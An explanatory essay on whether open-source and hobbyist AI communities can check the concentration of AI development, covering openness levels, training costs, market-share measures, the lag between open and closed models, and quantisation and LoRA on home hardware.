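# Open-source AI communities and hobbyist experimentation as a check on concentrated AI development

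## Background: how AI models are made, and what "open" means

Open-source AI communities are loose networks of volunteers, academics, non-profit organisations and small firms that build AI models in public, or modify models others have published and share the results. Some members are hobbyists who work in their own time and at their own expense. Most of this work is on language models, which are programs that read and write text and computer code. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable language models, and they mostly sell access to them without releasing the models themselves. Supporters of open development see the communities as a check on these companies. A check here means anything that limits what a powerful developer can do, whether by offering people an alternative, exposing the developer's conduct or matching its capability.

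How much open-source communities can check concentrated AI development depends on what a company releases when it calls a model "open". This varies a great deal, and understanding the differences requires knowing how models are made.

### From raw text to a running model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units connected in layers. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight ("parameter" means nearly the same), and a large model has billions or trillions of weights. In the first and most expensive stage of training, called pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and has it predict each token from the ones before. Whenever the prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues,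 2026) reports that the first generation of Apertus, a Swiss family of models, was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. The result of training is a file of numbers that contains everything the model has learned, which is why the argument over openness is largely about who may have that file.

Pretraining produces a "base model", which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises bad ones. Models usually learn to refuse harmful requests during post-training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that post-training takes a moderate amount of compute (processing power) and a great deal of labour. It adds that recent gains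 in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, and less from making models larger.

Running a finished model is called inference. Each token of an answer requires another pass through the network, so long answers take more computation than short ones, and models that "reason" by writing out intermediate steps take even more. The public usually uses a model as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. The filters and monitoring in such a system stay on the company's machines, so someone who downloads a model's weights gets the refusals trained into the model but none of the surrounding system.

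### What each stage costs

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and pretraining one takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, a pace that would take it past a billion dollars by 2027. Estimates by the research group Epoch AI, charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, put the most expensive run as of July 2026 still in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. That is closer to doubling every year, though these are outsiders' estimates and are very uncertain.

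The final training run also accounts for only a minority of a developer's spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs behind released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that publish weights, spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute over roughly comparable twelve-month periods. Final runs took perhaps 23% and 12% of that, respectively, or around $30 million each. Both companies spent far less than OpenAI, but still more than any volunteer group has. Spending by the leading companies has since grown, and Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs reached almost $10 billion between July and September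 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Costs fall steeply below that level. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, trained the 32-billion-parameter version of its Olmo 3 model in about 56 days on 1,024 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. An online summary of the technical report, *Olmo 3*, estimates the cost at $2.75 million, or two dollars per chip-hour. Pretraining took 47 of those days and post-training took nine, so post-training cost about $440,000 at the same rate. Post-training can also cost much less. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation. Using a model costs almost nothing by comparison. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives a price of $15 per million tokens of output for Kimi K3, one of the strongest downloadable models, so a thousand-token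 answer costs 1.5 cents.

Only a few companies can pretrain models at the frontier, the highest level of capability any model has reached. A well-funded institute can pretrain a smaller model. If somebody else has published a model to start from, university groups and small firms can post-train it, and individuals can do modest forms of post-training.

### The ladder of openness

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) separates two things that the word "open" covers. Completeness concerns which materials a developer releases (weights, code, data and documents). Openness in the narrower sense concerns what the licence lets people do with them. Most releases still fall into one of four levels.

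| | Use | Run privately | Alter | Audit | Retrain from scratch | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | On the developer's terms | No | Only through the developer's own fine-tuning service, if it has one | By testing from outside | No | Anthropic's Claude |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | Within the licence | Yes | Within the licence | The finished model, without its data | No | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 |
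| Open weights, permissive licence | For any purpose | Yes | Yes | The finished model, without its data | No | Arcee AI's Trinity |
| Fully open | For any purpose | Yes | Yes | Model, data and training code | Yes, given the compute | Apertus 1.5, Olmo 3 |

Users of a closed service send requests to the developer's machines and get answers back. The developer can log the requests, change the model overnight or withdraw it. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, as OpenAI has done with GPT-5, but the customer never gets a copy of the altered model.

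Publishing the weights lets users run the model on their own hardware, if it is powerful enough. They can keep sensitive data on site, the developer cannot switch the model off, and researchers can examine its internal computations. The licence has limited effect because the file is the same whatever the terms are. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats the episode as a sign of how limited enforcement is. Licence terms matter more to companies with customers and legal departments.

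A permissive licence removes that worry. LF AI & Data, the AI branch of the Linux Foundation, defines an open licence in *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2025) as one that allows "unrestricted usage, study, modification, and redistribution for any purpose". Many developers use software licences for their models, but these fit badly because weights are closer to data than to source code. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence written for models, and announced that the chip-maker NVIDIA would adopt it for future releases of several model families, including Nemotron. Arcee AI did the same for every model in its Trinity family, as described in *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1*.

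None of this shows the user what went into the model. Researchers who suspect that a test question was in the training data, or who want to trace a bias to its source, can only infer the answer. A fully open release provides this information. Apertus 1.5, built by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre with many partners, comes with its weights, snapshots of the weights during training, the training code and the recipes for preparing the data. Anyone can download the training datasets. The models have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but the download page also records the user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy, so access still has a condition.

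Some models do not fit the ladder. The international BigScience project published the weights, data and code of its model BLOOM but restricted what people may use it for, so BLOOM's release is more complete than Trinity's but its terms are more restrictive.

### What may call itself open source

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. Because these freedoms are of little use without the system's components, the developer must also release the parameters, the complete source code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent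 system".

The data requirement is disputed because it doesn't require developers to release all their training data. They must share whatever data they lawfully can and say where to find or buy data held by others, but they only have to describe the rest. Some people believe that anything less than full access to the data undermines reproducibility, transparency and security. The Open Source Initiative, in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, replies that privacy and copyright law often permit training on material that nobody may pass on, such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. It adds that the volunteers who worked on the definition thought the code mattered more than the data for modifying a system. This seems right for modifying a system but is less convincing for auditing one, because a description of the data is a poor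 substitute for being able to search it. Auditing is a large part of what outsiders would have to do to act as a check on AI developers.

White and colleagues' Model Openness Framework, which the Linux Foundation has made into a specification, grades releases instead of passing or failing them. It lists 17 components in three ascending classes:

- Class III, Open Model: the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results and short descriptions of the model and its data.
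- Class II, Open Tooling: all of that, plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model.
- Class I, Open Science: all of that, plus a research paper, the datasets, the code that prepared them and intermediate snapshots of the weights.

The framework is as strict about licences as the Initiative. A release whose weights come under a restrictive licence does not qualify for any class. The two schemes differ on training code and data. A Class III release with no training code qualifies as an "Open Model" but fails the Open Source AI Definition. A hospital's model trained on confidential patient records could satisfy the Definition if the hospital described the data well enough, but it could not qualify for Class I, which requires the datasets themselves.

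Few well-known models meet the Definition. When volunteers tested it, research models such as EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo passed, as did Google's older T5, while Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Mixtral had a standard permissive licence but failed because materials were missing. The Open Source Initiative notes in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that half of the ten most-used open models in 2026 had a licence it had approved. However, an approved licence on the weights does not make a model open source.

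*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documents behind 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Of the 27 open-weight releases, none provided training code or data that an outsider could replicate. Their average score was 5.19 out of 24, against 16.07 for the 14 fully open releases. The paper notes that part of this gap results from the grouping itself, because access to code and data helped decide which group a model went into. The trend within model families is more informative. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next, disclosure fell 11 times and rose only six, and DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3. Even among the fully open releases, none met the criterion on overlap between training data and test questions.

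Developers hold materials back for several reasons. Özcan and colleagues mention competitive advantage and privacy, and the legal doubts about passing on training data apply to companies as much as to hospitals. White and colleagues also blame confusion about what a software licence covers, and "openwashing", the practice of using open source's good reputation to promote a release that is barely open.

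### Two hard cases

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters in files totalling 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's information page, lists a data-centre server as compatible hardware, and almost no one could run the model at home. Its licence is more restrictive than that of its predecessor, K2, which had a permissive, lightly altered version of the MIT software licence that asked only very large businesses to display the model's name. Under K3's terms, a company that sells access to models as a service, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Willison gives Moonshot credit for calling the model "open weight" and never "open source".

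Ordinary users benefit from Kimi K3's openness indirectly, through the companies that host it. When Willison wrote, seven providers offered the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price, so a customer unhappy with one host could move to another without changing models. This gives users a capable alternative to closed services. In Moonshot's own results, K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, K3 trailed Fable 5 by 43.5 to 53.3 when neither model could use tools. However, the licence constrains hosting companies in particular, so Moonshot keeps some leverage over the services through which nearly everyone uses the model.

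Instella-MoE is the opposite case, a small model whose development is documented in detail. It has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion of them for each token, while Kimi K3 has about 175 times as many parameters in total. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a release of everything from pretraining onwards: weights from each major stage, data mixtures, training code and evaluation methods. Outsiders can inspect every step, and a lab with enough chips can repeat them. But people who need Claude or Kimi K3 for difficult work could not switch to it. Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models still trail open-weight ones, although they report that their own 8-billion-parameter Apertus follows instructions better than every model they compared it with.

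Any claim that "open AI" restrains the large companies needs to specify the kind of openness, because Kimi K3 offers an alternative that outsiders cannot fully examine, while Instella-MoE can be fully examined but is not an alternative to frontier models. The right to retrain a model is also useful only to people with enough compute to do it. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* announcement stresses that the Olmo 3 models "aren't huge", but repeating even that work would cost millions.

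### Why release runs in one direction

A company can open a closed model whenever it likes, but it cannot reverse that decision once thousands of people have downloaded the file, because deleting the original leaves their copies untouched. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call releases "one-directional" for this reason in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual misusers, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere.

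The provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas the publisher of weights can only release a new version and hope that people adopt it. No company can take away or quietly alter weights that someone has downloaded, which benefits criminals as well as legitimate users. The developer's remaining choice is when to publish. Z.ai, for example, delayed the release of its model GLM-5.3.

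An open release cannot be undone, but it does not bind the developer's later models. Moonshot set stricter terms for K3, though it could not tighten the terms on copies of K2 that people already held. Any developer can also stop publishing models altogether.

### A short history

Volunteers built some of the early open large language models. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of enthusiasts on a chat server who wanted an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, and in 2021 it published GPT-Neo and GPT-J. BigScience, a collaboration of over a thousand researchers, trained the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and released it in 2022.

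Companies then took over the supply of strong models. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted them on a public file-sharing network. Hobbyists soon ran versions on laptops, and academics cheaply fine-tuned the model into assistants. Meta released Llama 2 that July under a licence allowing most commercial use.

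In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. That August OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

By 2026, Chinese developers were supplying most of the leading open-weight models, including Kimi K3. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. In October, it ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

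### Who belongs to the community

The word "community" here covers the people and organisations that work on models in the open and share what they make, including volunteer groups like EleutherAI, academic labs, non-profits and small firms. A hobbyist is a member whose work isn't supported by an employer or grant, and who typically downloads a model, adapts it at home and posts the result. White and colleagues count hobbyists as producers if they train a model themselves, and as consumers if they only alter someone else's. Most hobbyists are consumers by that definition.

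Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta can be thought of as the community's suppliers. They publish weights that others build on, but they alone decide what to train and when to release it. Their position matters because use is concentrated in a small number of models. Of the more than two million models on Hugging Face, about 200 account for nearly half of all downloads.

Ai2 and the Swiss universities sit between the two. They share nearly everything, as volunteers would, but have more money than volunteers do. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA to build open models for science. NVIDIA also makes the chips that the closed companies depend on.

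## What it means for AI development to be concentrated, and how to measure it

AI development is concentrated to the extent that a few companies or governments hold what everyone else would need to build AI, use it or decide how people may use it. At least five things can be concentrated in this sense:

- chips and data centres, the hardware for training and running models;
- the training of frontier models;
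- the supply of AI services to people and businesses that don't build models themselves;
- the skill and knowledge needed to build or adapt models;
- the power to set rules for using models, which developers exercise through licences and terms of service, and governments through law.

AI development can become more concentrated by one measure and less concentrated by another. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that companies' share of downloads among the most popular models on Hugging Face fell over roughly the same period, from 45% in 2023 to 37% in 2025.

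### Hardware and frontier training

Nobody publishes a full register of who owns AI chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates ownership from the main chip suppliers' sales. It divides those sales among buyers using company disclosures and analysts' reports, then converts everything into the equivalent number of NVIDIA H100 chips. Google owns the most, around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China, so they probably understate the Chinese share.

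The companies that own compute are not always the ones using it, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1 million and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, 0.6 million. The order at the top is uncertain, since DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, but these labs are clearly far ahead of everyone else. OpenAI had about 1,700 times as much compute available as Ai2 used to train Olmo 3. A lot of the world's AI compute still goes to other users, but Epoch AI thinks the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years.

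The simplest way to measure concentration in frontier training is to count who has held the lead. Epoch AI found that American developers built every frontier model from 2023 to about the end of 2025, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging between four and 14 months. Frontier training is the most concentrated of the five layers, and volunteers have no presence in it.

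### The market for AI services

The three largest providers account for 88% of business use of language models, according to an often-quoted figure from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, an annual report by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). The report puts Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. In November 2025, Menlo and a research company asked 495 people who make decisions about AI at American businesses what proportion of their AI work ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each application and compared the results with published financial figures.

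Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which the report discloses, and Anthropic came first. Another venture-capital firm, a16z, ran its own survey and gave OpenAI about 56% of business spending. I would not be surprised if

 the choice of respondents explained much of the difference, but both surveys describe a market with the same three main suppliers. The 88% is therefore better evidence about the group than about the order within it. It is also an estimate of spending, although the report calls it "usage" in places. Menlo's mid-2025 edition, Menlo Ventures (2025), defined market share as usage and not spending, so comparisons between editions are shaky.

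Economists often summarise shares like these with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. With shares in per cent, it runs from near zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 (100²) for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 40% of a market adds 1,600 to the index, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total.

On Menlo's figures for 2025, the calculation is:

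40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

The remaining 12% adds almost nothing if many small providers share it, and 144 if one firm holds it all, so the index lies between 2,770 and 2,914. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which here is about 3.6.

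The same report gives OpenAI 50% of the market in 2023, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%. Those three shares alone produce an index of 2,693. OpenAI then lost nearly half its share, but most of that went to two other large companies, and the market stayed about as concentrated.

Open models look more widely used when measured by traffic instead of revenue. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. Open models are cheap, so they can account for a lot of traffic but little revenue.

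### Who makes the models people download

The best evidence on participation comes from Longpre and colleagues, who obtained Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, which has an interest in open models looking popular, but outsiders could not have done the study without its data. The researchers counted one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

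The sample for closer study combined the 200 most-downloaded models of each week, 2,875 in all. Paid annotators recorded details such as how each model was trained and whether its data was available. All 2,875 models together made up 49.6% of downloads, so the common claim that just 200 models account for half of all downloads is a misreading of this sample.

Old models distort download counts because software keeps fetching them automatically. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running models, has an automated test that repeatedly downloads an obsolete model, OPT-125M. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation in much of their analysis.

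A study of open-model downloads found that concentration fell and then began to rise again. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads. After the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, thousands of hobbyists made add-ons that taught it particular artistic styles. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than 50%. The renewed concentration began in 2025 and centered on Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team accounted for 14% of downloads of models created in the preceding year.

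Hugging Face (2026) repeated the study's main participation figures in its spring report, in which independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's fell from around 70% to 37%. The yearly figures in Longpre and colleagues' paper show that most of the independents' rise had happened by 2023, when their share reached 34%. It peaked at just under 40% in 2024 and fell slightly in 2025. These percentages describe only the sample of most-downloaded models, not everything on the platform.

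Hugging Face reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year, while Longpre and colleagues put China's share at 17.1% and the United States' at 15.8%. The estimates for China may differ because they use different totals. Longpre and colleagues included models from individuals and online groups with no assigned country, which accounted for well over half of recent downloads in their study. Excluding those models raises China's share to about 40%.

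### What a download shows

Download counts don't measure whether people use a model, how much they use it, or for what. A hosting company can download Kimi K3 once and serve it to thousands of customers, while a hobbyist can download ten models in an evening and delete nine of them.

Download counts can also attribute models to independent developers who didn't build them. Many independents repackage other people's models, for example by quantising them, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller hardware. Three online groups that specialise in such conversions accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. If someone downloads a compressed copy of DeepSeek's R1 from one of these groups, the download counts towards the group unless researchers trace the copy back to DeepSeek. Longpre and colleagues traced copies back to the original developers in only some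 of their analyses.

Most of the downloaded models are also unlike ChatGPT. Only about a fifth of downloads in 2025 were of models that generate text, and many of the rest were image generators or tools for search and classification. The median downloaded model had 406 million parameters, barely more than in 2023, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The participation figures are good evidence that the skill to adapt and share models has spread widely, but they provide almost no evidence about who can train a frontier model.

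### Knowledge and rules

More people are working with downloaded models, and hobbyists could do more with them in 2025 than in 2022, but it has become harder to find out how the underlying models were made. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, models with available training data accounted for 79% of downloads up to 2022 and about 40% in 2025. The share for models whose makers disclosed nothing about their data rose from 10% to 43%.

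Secrecy about methods seems not to last as long. Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe a cycle in which one lab makes an advance, others work out how it was done, and the lead shrinks. Distillation speeds up the cycle.

No index exists for the power to set rules, so it has to be measured indirectly. Anyone who uses a closed model must accept its provider's terms, so Menlo's market shares roughly indicate whose terms govern business use. Conditions on downloads are still uncommon, though models that require users to accept terms or share information first rose from almost no downloads up to 2022 to 3.6% in 2025. Over the same years, models with no documented licence grew from 17% of downloads to 31%, which leaves their users unsure of what they may do. None of these figures measures the power of governments, which can override any licence.

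### How far open models lag

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and the first open-weight model reaching it. It measures how long a lead in frontier training lasts before the public can download a similar model.

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of four months uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date when the world's leading model was not significantly better. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, scoring 153.5. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times on resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in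 at least 5% of the runs. This rule is generous, and requiring a strictly higher score would raise the average lag from four months to six.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag at around three months. That figure was an average over nearly three years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the later estimate is weak evidence that the lag has grown.

The choice of tests has a larger effect on the measured lag between open and closed models. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks set score thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after a closed model an open model passed each threshold. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily see.

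This is probably because developers of open models tune them more heavily towards public tests, which Epoch gives as a reason its own figure may be too low. Private results can also be unreliable. Testers often run open models through outside hosts to protect their questions, and a badly configured host can lower the score. Some closed developers have also had access to supposedly private questions, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

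The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models, close to the private-test figure. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* summarises the results. In July, CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model at its release, but that it was still behind the American frontier.

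Newer estimates of the lag between open and closed models, based largely on public tests, are shorter. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. In August, Cloutier and colleagues compared how long open models had taken to match the closed models that began each phase of development. For reasoning models, it took 8.5 months. For agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, it took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

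Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each phase, but three phases, which they defined themselves, are a weak basis for a forecast. Their experience also suggests that benchmarks are limited, since Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their combined tests but they still preferred Fable for daily work.

The lag seems to be about three to six months for familiar tasks and eight to ten for unfamiliar ones. Epoch AI's later results on particular skills fall between these ranges. In September it reported a lag of about seven months in visual and spatial reasoning, and it has also found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

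All of these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but developers have their models earlier than that. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The lag should include such delays if the concern is what a company could do with a model it hasn't released.

### Three kinds of check

Open communities could limit a powerful developer in three ways, and each depends on different layers.

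Customers who have an alternative can leave a developer that raises its prices, worsens its service or imposes terms they dislike. The alternative only has to be good enough for the customer's purpose, so a lag of several months may not matter for routine work. The option to switch mainly limits a provider's power over the supply of services, but it also weakens the provider's power over rules, because people who run their own copy of a model don't have to accept the provider's terms of service.

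Outside scrutiny means people independent of a developer examine its models and publish what they find, to expose false claims and hidden faults. It depends more on knowledge and access than on capability, and the decline in data disclosure harms it directly. The lag also does not measure whether researchers can look inside closed models. Having Kimi K3's weights does not let them inspect Claude's, so they must either show that findings on open models carry over to closed ones or test the closed ones from outside.

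Matching capability means that others can do what the leading developer can do, which stops it from using a lead to dominate them. This is the most demanding of the three. Others must get a comparable model soon after the developer first has its own, and they need enough compute to use it on a comparable scale. A volunteer group can download the weights of a near-frontier model on the day of release, but it doesn't have hardware comparable to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s that OpenAI uses to run its models.

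## Adapting open models on ordinary hardware

A gaming computer is far less powerful than a data centre, and very few hobbyists train a model from scratch, but they can do a lot with one that somebody else has trained. They compress published models to fit their hardware, train small add-ons that change a model's style or skills, and combine several models into one. Some also write the software people need to use a model.

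### Making a model fit

A computer normally holds all of a model's weights in memory while it runs, and a shortage of memory is usually the first obstacle. The amount needed is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes of memory, more than many gaming graphics cards have. Quantised to 4 bits, the same model takes 3.5 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop.

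| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

The 744 billion figure comes from Z.ai's page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. SemiAnalysis counts 753 billion parameters in the published files, which adds about 5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter.

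Moonshot AI already publishes Kimi K3 in a 4-bit format, so hobbyists can't shrink it much further without going below 4 bits. The files total 1.56 terabytes, compared with the 1.4 terabytes expected at exactly 4 bits per weight. In this format, every 32 weights share an 8-bit scaling factor, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. Parts of the model stored at higher precision probably explain the rest.

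Both large models are "mixtures of experts", which divide most of their weights into blocks and use only a few blocks for each token. GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion parameters per token and Kimi K3 uses 104 billion. This design saves computation but not storage, because the next token may need different blocks. It also makes slow machines more usable than the models' total sizes suggest. At 4 bits, a computer running GLM-5.2 has to read about 20 gigabytes of weights for each token, so a good desktop, which reads roughly 100 gigabytes a second from memory, could produce at most five tokens a second.

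Few desktops have enough memory to hold the model. Apple's largest Mac Studio, which cost about $9,500 when it came out in 2025, has 512 gigabytes. That is enough for GLM-5.2 at 4 bits per weight, but Kimi K3 would have to be compressed to less than 1.5 bits per weight to fit.

### What quantisation costs in quality

The simplest 4-bit method divides the weights into groups of 32, stores one scaling factor for each group, and rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced values. If the values are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.0437 becomes 0.04. The error in each weight is small, but a model has billions of weights.

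Better quantization methods use more bits for the weights that matter most. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) applied 13 settings to Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. One popular 4-bit setting, Q4_K_M, cut the file size by 69%, from 15,317 to 4,685 mebibytes, in 42 seconds. The resulting file averages about 4.9 bits per weight, so "4-bit" is approximate.

Researchers often measure the damage from quantization by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. *Optimizing LLMs Using Quantization for Mobile Execution* (2025) cites earlier literature in which perplexity typically rises 2–5% at 8 bits and 5–15% at 4 bits, and adds that methods such as Q4_K_M tend to do better than simpler ones. In the llama.cpp project's own tests, Q4_K_M raised the perplexity of the older Llama 3 8B by less than 3%.

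Perplexity is an imperfect guide to whether a model still gets answers right, so tests on actual tasks are more useful. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtic et al., 2024) reports more than 500,000 evaluations of the Llama 3.1 models. An 8-bit floating-point format lost essentially no accuracy, a well-tuned 8-bit integer format lost 1–3%, and storing only the weights at 4 bits did about as well as the integer format. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu et al., 2025) also found that reasoning models could keep their accuracy with 4-bit weights, but that using fewer bits brought a serious risk of losing it. Both studies used careful methods that adjust the rounding to sample data, so someone who downloads a hastily converted file may get worse results.

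### How llama.cpp made this common

Quantisation existed long before hobbyists took it up, but Meta wrote its original LLaMA code for data-centre chips. In March 2023, shortly after the LLaMA weights leaked, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that ran the model on ordinary processors. According to its first description, the goal was to run LLaMA at 4 bits on a MacBook, and Gerganov had "hacked" the program together in an evening. In *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, Willison (2026) recalls running the 7-billion-parameter model on a laptop one night and the 13-billion one the next morning.

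Other developers built applications on llama.cpp, such as Ollama and LM Studio, which let people download and run a model without knowing how any of this works. Most users now download a converted file rather than quantising a model themselves, which gives the people who make the conversions some influence over which models others can run. Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face in February 2026, so a company now employs the people behind the main hobbyist tool, although the code remains open.

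Running a model locally is still less reliable than using a company's service. Gerganov, whom Willison quoted in March 2026, said that different groups develop the long chain of components between a typed request and the result, so what users see is "with very high probability still broken in some subtle way". Hobbyists who find an open model disappointing at coding may therefore be judging a faulty setup as much as the model.

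### Low-rank adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning needs much more memory than running a model because the training program stores several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model this way takes more than 780 gigabytes.

Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft had already found a way around most of this in *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix, W, and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner matrices:

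W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so the program trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or one for every 128 in the original. Multiplying B by A gives a correction the same size as W, but it can change the output in only 16 independent directions. LoRA relies on the assumption that a new task or style needs only a fairly simple change, however complicated the model is.

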